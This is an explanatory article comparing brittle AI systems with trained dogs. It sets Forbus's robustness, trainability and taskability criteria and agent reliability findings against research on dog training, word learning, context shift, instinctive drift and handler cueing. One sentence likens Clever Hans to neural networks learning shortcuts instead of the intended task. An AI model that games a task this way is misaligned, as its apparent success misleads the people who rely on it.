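# Brittle AI systems and trained animals: what robustness, trainability and taskability require

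## The comparison and its three terms

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one job well under the conditions their builders had in mind but fail, sometimes absurdly, when conditions differ slightly. To keep such a system working, trained staff watch it, collect fresh data, correct its rules and retrain it. A working dog doesn't need such staff. People who know nothing about its brain teach it to fetch or search, tell it what they want on a given day, and rely on it for years in weather and places nobody planned for. Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, asked what would happen if AI systems were as robust, trainable and taskable as dogs.

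### Where the question comes from

Forbus asked the question in a set of slides that circulates in reposted copies, one of which has "dogs" where another has "mammals". The slides probably come from the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 1*, which Forbus chaired with Marie desJardins in Chicago in November 2018, because the contributors they name match its attendance list. The workshop was one of three that contributed to a 20-year plan for AI research in the United States. The choice of animal matters little, though dogs are the better example because people train and direct them for work, unlike most mammals.

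Forbus's published work supplies the argument behind the slide. *Software Social Organisms* (Forbus, 2016) argues that building human-level AI amounts to building software that can take part in human culture as an apprentice does. No single test would then measure progress; researchers would have to look at how much an apprentice system can learn, in how many fields, and through which kinds of interaction. *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Forbus and Hinrichs, 2017) adds the point on which the comparison with animals rests. People cannot read what a colleague or a dog has stored in its head, yet they work together, and they should be able to work with a machine in the same way.

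There is also a practical reason. Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs (2008), in *Companion Cognitive Systems*, pointed out that their research system's knowledge base already held several million facts. They expected that once the system had learnt much of its knowledge by itself, relying only on reading through it by hand would be hopeless.

Forbus calls the usual alternative a "pipeline", a machine whose designers fixed its structure for a particular range of tasks. Forbus's OECD chapter, *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, gave voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Assistant as examples. Engineers constantly update or replace the assistants' parts as circumstances change, and when the kind of task changes, people have to work out what new knowledge the system needs and how to get it. Forbus guessed that each assistant has hundreds to thousands of engineers,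 a figure the companies don't disclose. The argument does not need an exact number, because an assistant that adapted itself to each owner's life could not depend on a team of that kind for every owner. In the same chapter, Forbus expected people to come to trust complex AI systems more through experience, as they trust working dogs and draft horses, than through engineering checks.

In *Rebalancing Our AI Portfolio*, Forbus (2024) asked for systems that learn models people can inspect, for the sake of trust and debugging. This is consistent with the comparison with dogs, which requires only that ordinary users be able to manage without inspecting a system's internals.

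### What the words mean

A *brittle* system works well in the conditions it was built for and fails abruptly just outside them. Forbus's OECD chapter uses the word slightly more narrowly, for systems in which small changes to the input lead to dramatically different outputs. A *robust* system keeps working when conditions change, or fails mildly and recovers. A *trainable* system can gain a lasting new skill from a teacher's rewards, demonstrations or corrections. A *taskable* system takes on a new task when someone commands or explains it, without having to be rebuilt first.

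A dog that fetches a canvas dummy across a dry field is robust if, without new training or instructions, it still brings the dummy back in heavy rain or after losing the scent and finding it again. It is trainable if it learns to fetch a bunch of keys too after its owner spends some evenings rewarding it for picking them up. It is taskable if, when the dummy and keys both lie in the grass, it brings whichever one the owner names. A dog can have any of these abilities and lack the others. It might fetch the dummy in all weathers but never learn to fetch a second object, or learn to fetch both but bring back the one it likes better instead of the one the owner names.

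In this comparison, trainability depends on whether a non-expert can do the teaching, meaning someone who knows the task but not how the learner works inside. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, learnt a skill, but Forbus cites an estimate that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as much Go as it did. Nobody could train a dog or an office assistant that way, and an office assistant picks up a routine task without hundreds of examples.

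Training and tasking are harder to separate than the example suggests. For a dog, tasking depends on earlier training, because the word "keys" means nothing to it until someone has taught it. An employee, however, can listen to an explanation of an unfamiliar job and start on it. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) sets this as a goal for machines. In its proposal, a person instructs the agent much as they would instruct another person, and the agent works out the task from the exchange, so one conversation might both set the task and teach it. A workable way to separate the two is to check whether the learner can still do the job next month without hearing the explanation again. If it can, the conversation trained it as well as tasked it.

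Forbus's contrast also contains a fourth condition that the three adjectives leave out: the system has to run for months or years without people who understand its internals. Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs observed that natural intelligent systems operate continuously throughout their lives. Nobody reboots them, and people don't forget everything overnight. Dogs need food, vets and practice, but their owners never need to perform internal inspection. Here, internal inspection means reading or editing a system's code, rules, stored knowledge or other inner workings, as opposed to watching what it does.

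Without this condition, a company could meet the other three by hiring engineers to patch a brittle product every time it failed, retrain it overnight when customers wanted a new skill, and ship an extra module for each new task. From outside, the product would look robust, trainable and taskable. In an interview for Northwestern Engineering's *From Submissive Sidekick to Powerful Partner*, Forbus called this hidden labour "human fiddling behind the scenes" and predicted that it would soon go away.

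### The machines in the comparison

An *expert system* is a program of hand-written if-then rules that imitates a specialist in one field. Mycin, a well-known early example, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described such systems as narrowly focused on a single task and reliant mostly on ready-made tactics, seldom on first principles. They also noted that the rules often don't state the limits of the knowledge they contain. This partly explains why such programs fail abruptly. A program with no rule for recognising cases outside its field will apply the rules it has to them, and only someone who can read those rules can add the missing one.

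A *neural network* consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Instead of the rules an expert system uses, it has *weights*, numbers on the connections between units that determine its output for each input. *Training* sets the weights. In the most common form, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed while people use the network. Forbus describes the trained network as an approximation that often gives reasonable outputs for inputs close to the training examples but can give arbitrarily wrong ones for inputs outside them. A network is also harder to repair than an expert system, because its weights typically have no clear interpretation, so a specialist cannot find the faulty part and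 rewrite it.

A *language model* is a neural network that responds to instructions and is trained on large amounts of text, and now often on images and actions too. Its *context* is the text and other input available to it while it works, such as the user's request, the conversation so far and any attached documents. When a user corrects a language model, the correction enters the context and can take effect at once. The model's weights do not change, so the correction is lost when the session ends unless other software has stored it. Dogs are closer to the reverse case, since a dog needs many repetitions to learn a new word but then remembers it.

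An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for example by operating software or moving a robot. In many current agents, a language model chooses the actions.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Complaints about narrow AI are much older than Forbus's slide. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) of Stanford University, one of the field's founding researchers, recalled that AI had first aimed to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, then shifted to highly specialised "performance programs". Nilsson thought the field was about to return to generality, and that the new general programwould use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. The return took longer than the article implied, but the description fits a present-day agent that uses a search engine or a calculator fairly well.

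In 2005 Nilsson proposed a test for human-level AI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the employment test. To pass, machines would have to be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs from teachers, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. The slides for Nilsson's 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, include roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor among the sample jobs. They trace the idea of educating a simple program back to Alan Turing's "child programme" and note that little work was then going towards human-level AI.

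"Educable" is close to "trainable". The employment test is in most respects far more demanding than anything people ask of a dog, but it is weaker in one respect, because a machine could pass even if it needed a team of specialists to teach it each job and another team to keep it running.

The most careful definitions come from research on cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed framework of memory, reasoning and learning meant to support many tasks, in the way that one computer can run many programs. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, called such frameworks in some ways the antithesis of expert systems and set out criteria for judging them. The first criteria form a family:

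- Generality is the range of environments in which an architecture supports intelligent behaviour.
- Versatility is how little effort developers need to get that behaviour in each environment.
- Taskability is the ability to carry out different tasks in response to goals or other commands from a human or another agent. The more tasks the architecture can perform on command, and the more diverse they are, the more taskable it is.

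Taskability describes what someone can get a finished system to do by asking, whereas generality and versatility describe what developers can build from an architecture. That is presumably why taskability suits a comparison with dogs.

Trainability corresponds roughly to what Langley and colleagues call improvability. A system can improve when a programmer or user adds knowledge directly, which they would measure by how fast performance rises per hour of the programmer's time. It can also learn from its own experience, which they would measure by plotting performance against experience as the system works. They reject the standard machine learning method of training a system on one set of cases and testing it on another, because a system that operates continuously has no such break between learning and use.

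Langley and colleagues' last criterion, autonomy and extended operation, covers robustness and something like Forbus's fourth condition. An architecture should not fail in unexpected situations or slow down as it accumulates experience over long periods. They suggest putting a system in an open-ended setting, such as a simulated planetary expedition, and measuring how long it lasts before it fails or stops acting, and how often it asks for instructions. These measures vary by degree, so "as robust as a dog" describes a level on a scale.

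### The premise in December 2026

The leading AI systems no longer occupy narrow niches. The strongest language models are general, and they take instructions in ordinary language from people who know nothing about how the models work. Working as agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By Langley and colleagues' definition, they are far more taskable than any dog. In 2024 Forbus still thought language models were more likely to become components of cognitive architectures than a basis for them, but so far the most capable agents have a language model at the centre and other software around it.

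In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Narayanan (2026) tested 15 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The companion results in Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* cover 24 months of models and show moderate improvement on highly structured tasks but barely any on open-ended ones. Agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it every time. If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is enough for a demonstration. Its chance of succeeding all five times, as a daily chore requires, is only about 33%. The paper first appeared in February 2026 and newer models have come out since, so the gap between capability and reliability may have narrowed.

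Lasting learning from users is also unsettled, since what a user teaches a language model normally stays in the context or in stored notes and does not change the model's weights. Forbus's group has met the same problem in Companions, a different kind of system. *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2025) reports that most of the system's learning took place within particular experiments and left few permanent changes in its knowledge base. Physical work depends on bodies as well as models, and Forbus's OECD chapter identifies materials and mechanical engineering as bottlenecks that make progress in robotics hard to estimate. Users of a leading model do not need to understand its internals, but its upkeep still depends on engineers at the company that runs it, who retrain, patch and replace it.

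## How a dog is taught a task

An owner who wants a dog to bring the keys cannot explain the job to it. The owner can only reward the dog when it does the right thing, so that it does that thing more often. Psychologists call this *positive reinforcement*. Most of the skill lies in making clear which of the dog's actions earned the reward, and in asking at each stage for something it can nearly do already.

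### Reward and marker

The reward can be anything the dog wants. In *Dog ownership satisfaction determinants in the owner-dog relationship and the dog's behaviour*, a survey of about 970 owners, 75% trained with food and 57% with play. In *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, Pilley and Reid (2010) taught a dog named Chaser more than a thousand object names, rewarding her mainly with tugging, ball chasing, walks and petting. These worked better for Chaser than food, distracted her less and kept their appeal longer.

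The reward also has to come quickly. If a dog picks up the keys, drops them and looks round for its owner before it gets a biscuit, the biscuit may strengthen the wrong action. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, a study of miniature pigs, cites an experiment in which rats learnt a discrimination task. Rats whose reward came five seconds late needed a median of 580 trials, while those that got an immediate signal that the reward was coming learnt the task in about 20.

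Many trainers therefore use a *marker*, a brief sound such as a click or a short word, when the dog gets something right. The sound means nothing to the dog at first, so the trainer has to pair it with the reward. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, taught 28 young Labradors to find a smell, 14 of them with a clicker. Before the clicker group had any lessons, the trainer clicked and handed over a ball 20 times in a row.

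A rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 describes how an association of this kind grows:

change in V = α × (λ − V)

V is how strongly the dog expects a reward when it hears the click, λ is the reward that actually comes, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The dog learns in proportion to its surprise. Suppose that the ball is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.3 and the dog starts with no expectation at all:

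| Trial | Expected reward (V) | Actual reward (λ) | Gap | Change in V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.103 | 0.760 |

The gains shrink as the dog comes to expect the ball. At this rate V would reach 0.999 after 20 pairings, so one short session is enough. If the trainer clicked on the fifth trial but gave no ball, the gap would be −0.76 and V would fall by 0.228, to about 0.53.

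When several signals come together, V in the formula is the sum of the expectations they raise. If the dog already expects a ball, with a strength of 0.9, whenever the trainer's hand moves to a pocket, a click at the same moment gains only 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03 on its first trial, a tenth of what it would gain alone. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and it is a good reason to click before reaching for the ball. Lazarowski and colleagues warn of a similar problem in detection work, where a dog may learn to respond to the trainer's body language instead of the smell. The formula covers only what an animal expects from a signal, not which actions it will try, and researchers have had to modify it where its predictions failed.

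There is little evidence that a marker speeds up the learning of simple tasks. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) compared food alone, food with a spoken marker and food with a click in three experiments on shelter puppies. The click was never significantly better than food alone, and in one experiment the spoken marker was worse. *Function matters*, a 2018 review, found the same in four of five studies, but noted that they had taught simple actions with the food close at hand. In the last stage of the detection dogs' training, when they worked off the leash and the trainer had to stand about 2.5 metres away, dogs with a clicker needed 36 trials on average and the others 68. In the earlier stages the two groups did not differ significantly. A marker is probably worth having when the trainer can't deliver the reward in time, but it isn't needed when the trainer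 is beside the dog with food in hand.

### Building up the task

A dog that has never carried keys will not fetch them at first, so the owner cannot start by rewarding the whole task. In *shaping by successive approximations*, the owner rewards steps towards it. The dog is rewarded for looking at the keys, then only for walking up to them, then only for touching them, and so on through gripping, lifting and carrying.

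Gilchrist and colleagues reduced shaping to a rule that anyone could follow. Their puppies first had to sit for one second to earn a reward. After three successes in a row, the requirement rose to four seconds, then to seven. After two failures in a row, it dropped back a level. Under this rule, repeated failure means the trainer made the step too big.

The spoken *cue* comes after the dog has learned the behavior. Lazarowski and colleagues first got their dogs to sit by holding a ball over the dogs' heads, or by waiting and rewarding any dog that sat on its own. Once a dog was sitting reliably, the trainer added the word "sit" and gradually dropped the gestures. If the trainer had used the word from the start, the dog would have heard it while doing many other things. To pass, the dog had to sit within three seconds of hearing the word in eight trials out of ten.

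*Chaining* joins separate actions into a sequence. To fetch the keys, the dog has to go to them, pick them up, carry them back and let go, and finishing each action puts it in position for the next. Lazarowski and colleagues' dogs had to learn a comparable sequence:

- The dog walked along three boxes and held its nose for two seconds at the one with the target smell.
- With five boxes, it also had to sit at the right one.
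- The trainers then added other smells, and the dog had to turn its head towards the target after sitting.
- In the last stage it did all this off the leash, without help, and held the position for at least two seconds.

Adding up the average for each stage, including the lessons in sitting, the dogs took about 210 trials with a clicker and 260 without.

All of this happened in one empty room. The trainers then hid the smell in six places around a university athletics building, in cabinets, drawers and boxes. Of the 27 dogs whose results counted, 16 sat without prompting at the first hiding place. Nine of the other 11 visibly recognised the smell but did not sit, so recognising the smell seems to have carried over better than sitting in response to it. The researchers left out a 28th dog, which was too distracted by the crowds and noise of a cheerleading camp to search. An owner likewise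 has to practise the task with the keys in the kitchen, then in the garden, then with visitors in the house, and even then the training can fail or fade.

### What the dog brings to the lesson

Shaping works on movements the dog can already make. Gilchrist and colleagues started with 110 puppies between 8 and 22 weeks old. Seven already knew how to sit on command, and 13 did not sit within 25 minutes. Nearly all the rest sat without being asked, which gave the trainer something to reward. Nobody had to teach the puppies to balance, bend their legs or find their way across a room. Similarly, the owner with the keys doesn't have to specify how the dog places its feet or adjusts its grip, and a detection trainer relies on a sense of smell that training could not provide.

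Dogs also have motives that rewards can act on, and people have bred some dogs to have especially strong ones. Pilley and Reid describe Chaser as a typical border collie, with boundless energy and an instinct to find, chase and herd, who responds readily to soft praise or correction. But stronger motivation does not always make a dog easier to train. Among the Labradors, those that cared most about the ball needed more trials to learn to sit, perhaps because they found it hard to keep still with a ball in view.

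A dog's attention to people may be its most useful trait for learning a task. Researchers usually measure it with an *object-choice test*, in which someone hides food in one of two or more containers, points to the one with the food and lets the animal choose. According to *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, puppies can follow a pointing hand at six weeks old, and dogs can also use a person's gaze, a nod or a bow. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* reports that dogs do better than chimpanzees at a hard version of the test, where the hand stays more than 50 centimetres from the container and the person stops pointing before the animal sets off.

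Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello suggested that dogs acquired such skills through domestication. *The Role of Life History and Familiarity* (2024) dates the origin of dogs from wolves to about 25,000–40,000 years ago, long enough for people to have favoured animals that understood them. The main evidence for the idea is that dogs do better than wolves on the hard pointing test by the age of three months, before they have had much time to learn it from people.

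Other comparisons fit the idea less well. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (2017) tested 11 wolves, 12 dogs that lived in packs and 10 pet dogs. All three groups used human communicative cues to find food more often than chance, and the researchers found no difference between them. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the wolves clearly had the ability. *Free-Ranging Dogs Are Capable of Utilizing Complex Human Pointing Cues* lists animals outside the dog family that respond to directional gestures from people, including horses, seals, elephants, cats and goats.

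Differences in temperament may explain part of the disagreement. Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that wolf pups also bit her more. An animal that is struggling or biting will miss a gesture that it might otherwise understand. Dogs were also more responsive in ordinary lessons. In *Training Reduces Stress in Human-Socialised Wolves*, dogs responded to 79% of their trainers' cues and wolves to 66%, with average response times of 0.5 and 1.2 seconds. Domestication may have given dogs a readiness to attend to people early in life and without struggling, more than a new ability, but this readiness is nearly as valuable to a teacher.

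### Learning what things are called

By this stage the dog brings the keys when they are the only thing on the floor. It may still not know what the word "keys" means, because it has never had to choose between the keys and another object.

Pilley and Reid taught Chaser to pick out toys by name. A trainer held up a new toy, pointed to it, said its name, hid it and asked her to find it. With no other toy on the floor, she could hardly go wrong. They then played for a few minutes, and the trainer said the name 20 to 40 times in each session. For the next two to four weeks, Chaser practised daily with the toy and other recent ones. To pass, she had to pick it out of eight toys eight times in a row, which would happen by luck about once in 17 million attempts. She learnt one or two names a day, and after three years she had passed on 1,022 toys. At four to five hours of training a day, that comes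 to between four and five hours per name, including rehearsal and her other lessons.

The researchers had to rule out the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's unintended movements. Every month they laid out toys in sets of 20 in one room while the trainer stayed in another and asked Chaser for them by name. She got at least 18 right in each of 145 such tests. In an auditorium with about 100 noisy students, she fetched 46 of 50 toys correctly.

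Rico, an earlier border collie, had learnt more than 200 names, but the psychologist Paul Bloom asked whether "sock" meant a sock to Rico or only the routine of fetching one. To test this with Chaser, Pilley and Reid asked her to take, paw or nose one of three toys, in combinations she had never practised. She got all 14 trials right, although a random guess would be right only one time in nine. This matters for taskability because a dog that can recombine words does not need a separate lesson for each task. If the result held for all her toys, three commands and 1,022 names would give over 3,000 tasks.

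Chaser could also work out a new name without a lesson. When she heard an unfamiliar word and there was one unfamiliar toy among seven she knew, she brought the unfamiliar one in all eight tests, though at first she stood among the toys until the trainer encouraged her. She needed rehearsal to remember the new names for long. Without it, she could pick out the newly named toy eight times out of eight right after each test, five times after ten minutes, and only once after a day.

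Most dogs can't do anything like this. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021) asked the owners of 34 dogs that liked fetching toys to spend three months teaching them two toy names. After a month the dogs chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Only one, a border collie named Oliva, learnt the names, and she then learnt 21 more in two months. Six dogs that already had a vocabulary learnt about seven new names a month in the same programme. More than half of the 34 were border collies, so breed alone doesn't explain the difference.

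Ordinary dogs learn commands for actions much more easily than names of objects. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* describes an earlier group of dogs that learned commands for actions but failed to learn any object names in four months. A dog that fetches the canvas dummy or the keys, whichever its owner names, is therefore already unusual. Some dogs have learnt the names of three to five useful things, such as a spoon, a brush or a key, but this took hundreds of repetitions, so most owners would do better to point at the object they want.

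Researchers call the exceptions *gifted word learners*. The rate of one dog in 34, about 3%, is probably too high, since Oliva's owner had entered her because she seemed special. *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-year search of social media and the press that confirmed 41 such dogs in nine countries. Over half were border collies, and the others included Labradors, Pomeranians and a Pekingese. These dogs learn fast and remember well. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2021), six of them learnt up to 12 new names in a week. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024), five gifted dogs each still knew between three and nine of 12 names two years after learning them.

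In a study published in *Current Biology* in September 2025, gifted dogs extended words they had been taught to new objects with the same use. Their owners first taught them to call some toys "pulls" and others "throws", depending on the game played with each toy. The toys in each group looked nothing alike. The owners then introduced new toys and played with them for a week without naming them. Scientific American's *Some Dogs Can Learn Categories like Human Toddlers Do* reports that the seven dogs that finished the study then fetched the right kind of toy about two thirds of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

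A 2026 study in *Science* tested whether gifted dogs can learn names from conversations that don't involve them. Ten dogs watched their owners pass a new toy to another person and talk about it. In a separate test, the owners named new toys to the dogs directly. The dogs heard each name for a total of eight minutes, according to *How dogs learn by overhearing*, published by Vetmeduni, the lead author's university in Vienna. Seven of the ten dogs learnt the names both ways. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Dogs Are ‘Gifted Word Learners’ That Learn Language by Eavesdropping* reports that on the first trials they were right 80% of the time after direct teaching and 100% after overhearing. Over the whole test, the figures were 90% and 80%. With only ten dogs, neither difference means much. Ordinary dogs did no better than chance. Juliane Kaminski, who had led the study of Rico, thought "word learning"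 too strong a term for the result, and another outside scientist wanted to see it repeated under tighter control.

It is still unclear what makes these dogs different. Sommese, Miklósi and colleagues (2026) found in *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* that gifted border collies explored toys much as other border collies did but were more inclined to take them to their owners, even when the owners ignored them. This habit might help a dog learn names, or it might result from years of naming games.

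### What the teacher has to know

Good teaching does not explain why some dogs are gifted at learning names. At least ten of the owners whose dogs failed in Fugazza and colleagues' programme were trainers or dog experts. Of the 35 owners of gifted dogs who answered Dror and colleagues' questionnaire, nine had never owned a dog before, and 26 had not set out to teach any names but noticed during play that their dog already knew some. Owners who later tried the same games with another puppy had no success.

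For ordinary tasks the teacher matters more. In the comparison of dogs and wolves, the trainer's identity accounted for about 23% of the variation in how often the animals responded. Good training is largely a matter of timing and consistency. Chaser had several trainers, so Pilley and Reid wrote each toy's name on it in permanent marker to make sure everyone used the same word. Rewards need to be consistent too. If only 60% of clicks bring food, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the dog's expectation of food will hover around 0.6 instead of climbing towards 1. *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed* reports that dogs rewarded at that ratio learned no faster and became more pessimistic in a test of how they approached an uncertain outcome.

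Ordinary people can learn to do this. *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour* reports on owners who learnt a procedure to stop their dogs jumping up at people. The owners were still carrying it out accurately five weeks later, and jumping also stayed infrequent in all four dogs with a person who had not trained them. That person was one of the researchers and knew the procedure, so the result may not extend to a visitor who doesn't know it. In *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition Ability*, owners used clickers to shape a new behaviour, touching a target with the nose, well enough for a laboratory experiment.

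These owners had instruction, as have most others. In the ownership survey, 78% had taken their dog to obedience classes at some time. Non-expert trainers have therefore often had a few lessons in teaching a dog, but none in how its brain works. Teaching a dog also takes patience. Of the 47 owners who joined Fugazza and colleagues' programme with untrained dogs, 13 gave up before the first test.

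A trainer does not need to know how a dog's brain works. People were training dogs thousands of years before neuroscientists found midbrain cells whose activity seems to track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes. When Chaser brought the wrong toy, her trainers did not need to know whether she had misheard the word, forgotten it or confused two stuffed animals. They put the other toys away and practised that one name until she could again pick out the toy eight times in a row.

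## How well dog training holds, and what it costs

A dog that always brings the keys when asked in the kitchen may do nothing when asked in the park. All its lessons took place in one room, probably with the same person standing in the same spot, so it could not learn that only the word mattered. In what psychologists call the *context shift effect*, a signal that reliably controls an animal's behaviour where it learnt the signal does so less reliably elsewhere.

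### From the kitchen to the park

Highly trained dogs show the effect too. Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, led explosives-detection dogs along one path with five hidden targets and another with none. The dogs soon searched the empty path less, and they missed many of the explosives that the researchers later hid there. Gazit and colleagues concluded that a behaviour that has died out in one place is very hard to restore there.

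An airport dog may search for months without encountering a real bomb. Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues point out in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies* that dogs trained with frequent targets tend to stop responding when they start work somewhere with few. Planting known targets in the workplace slows the decline, but this is often difficult or dangerous.

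The people present are also part of the context. In *Generalize or Personalize*, Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014) had someone forbid dogs to take a treat. The dogs disobeyed more often after that person left the room for a moment, or when they faced a stranger. The researchers suggest that dogs "forget" a rule when the human context changes, but perhaps these dogs were obeying the person and had never learnt a rule.

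The usual remedy is to practise in each new setting. Even for a command as simple as "wait", *Training Does Not Uniformly Increase Canine Self-Control* recommends separate lessons before dinner, before crossing a busy street and before greeting someone at the door. Varied training material helps for the same reason. *Canine Olfaction*, a review, describes dogs that had learnt the smell of potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. Of these dogs, 87% missed at least one of four mixtures containing it. Dogs that learn from mixtures from the start tend to do better.

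Trained dogs usually keep some of their skill in a new setting and lose some. The volunteers' dogs in *Diving in Nose First* found 94% of targets indoors, where they had trained. They found 70% in a simple field after a short time to adjust and, after training in that field, 61% in a more complex one. That is a clear loss, but a system that still does most of its job in a new kind of place isn't brittle. Some dogs also generalize beyond the examples they were taught. In *Animals can assign novel odours to a known category*, all three dogs that completed the test sorted unfamiliar smells into fire accelerants and other substances at better than chance.

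### When instinct takes over

More practice normally strengthens a trained behaviour, but sometimes it weakens it. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes such cases. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for exhibitions, television and advertising, and by 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

Trainers taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and fed them after every four or five coins. The pigs learnt quickly and worked eagerly. Weeks or months later they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer got enough food for the day. A raccoon with a similar task rubbed two coins together for minutes at a time instead of letting go of them. About a fifth of the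 chickens trained to peck a toy capsule off a slide instead dragged it into the cage and hammered it on the floor.

None of this behaviour earned any food, and hunger made it worse. The Brelands recognised it as rooting, washing and seed-cracking, which these species do to get food in nature, and called the change *instinctive drift*. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process was closer to Pavlovian conditioning, the kind of learning that gives a trainer's click its meaning. On that account, the coin came to signal food and the pig started to treat it as food, so the kind of learning that makes a click useful can also disrupt trained behaviour.

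The Brelands chose their examples from many failures and gave no overall failure rate, so the paper can't show how common drift is. It does show that rewards can't train every action with every object equally well. The Brelands concluded that a trainer has to know a species' instincts, evolutionary history and way of life, but people can learn these things by watching animals. They also found practical ways to work around drift, for example by exhibiting chickens as dancers when the birds kept scratching at a platform they only had to stand on.

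### Reading the person instead of the task

Chaser's trainers had to rule out the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof at shows in Germany in the early 1900s. A commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't, and he needed a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners tensed as Hans approached the right number of taps and relaxed when he reached it, which signaled him to stop. Hans's owner didn't know he was giving this signal, and Pfungst gave it even when he tried not to.

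Hans had found an easier way than arithmetic to earn his reward, much as neural networks can learn shortcuts. As long as his owner asked the questions, nobody could tell that he wasn't doing arithmetic.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, looked for a similar effect in 18 certified teams, each made up of a handler and a dog that searched for drugs, explosives or both. They used four rooms in a church that none of the teams knew. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, they told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets and that red paper would mark the spot in two of the rooms. There were no drugs or explosives to find in any room:

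- One room had neither paper nor decoys.
- One had red paper.
- One had decoys, sausages and tennis balls, to attract the dogs.
- One had red paper at a decoy.

Each team searched each room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. According to AviationPros, 21 searches had no alerts. The average number of alerts was similar in all four rooms, but in the rooms with paper, alerts clustered at the paper, and there were more there than at the sausages and balls. The paper meant something only to the handlers, so their beliefs must have affected where the alerts occurred.

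It is less clear how the handlers' expectations affected the alerts. A handler might have signalled to the dog without meaning to, or called an alert that the dog never gave. Nobody could check, because the researchers made no video, an omission that Ensminger and Papet (2011) criticised in *Cueing and Probable Cause*. They also objected that an experimenter had carried containers of marijuana and gunpowder into every room at the start of each day, which may have left a smell. A lingering smell could explain some of the alerts, but it is unlikely to explain why they clustered at pieces of paper. The handlers also expected targets in all four rooms, so the experiment can't show how many false alerts they would have reported without that expectation.

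Handlers were angry about the deception, and Lit told NPR that the study had been "a real career-ender". But one association of police dog handlers adopted a test in which the drugs are placed by rolling dice and nobody in the room knows where they are.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, ran a follow-up with video, using 20 professional teams and 39 sport scent-work teams. Two areas contained one target each and the third had none. Half the handlers knew the total number of targets, and the rest did not. In the empty area, 40% of the professionals and 51% of the sport handlers called a false alert, and knowing the total made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because informed and uninformed handlers reported similar expectations of finding something in the last area, and nobody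 had pointed them to a particular spot.

The videos also showed that when professional teams missed a target, the dog had sniffed near it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. Some of these dogs had probably noticed the smell without giving an alert that their handlers could recognize.

### How accurate detection dogs are

Detection dogs can be very accurate on a task that suits their training. *The utility and relative cost of using detection dogs* reports that two dogs trained to find the Julia Creek dunnart, a small threatened marsupial, detected all 46 targets in controlled trials and gave no false alerts.

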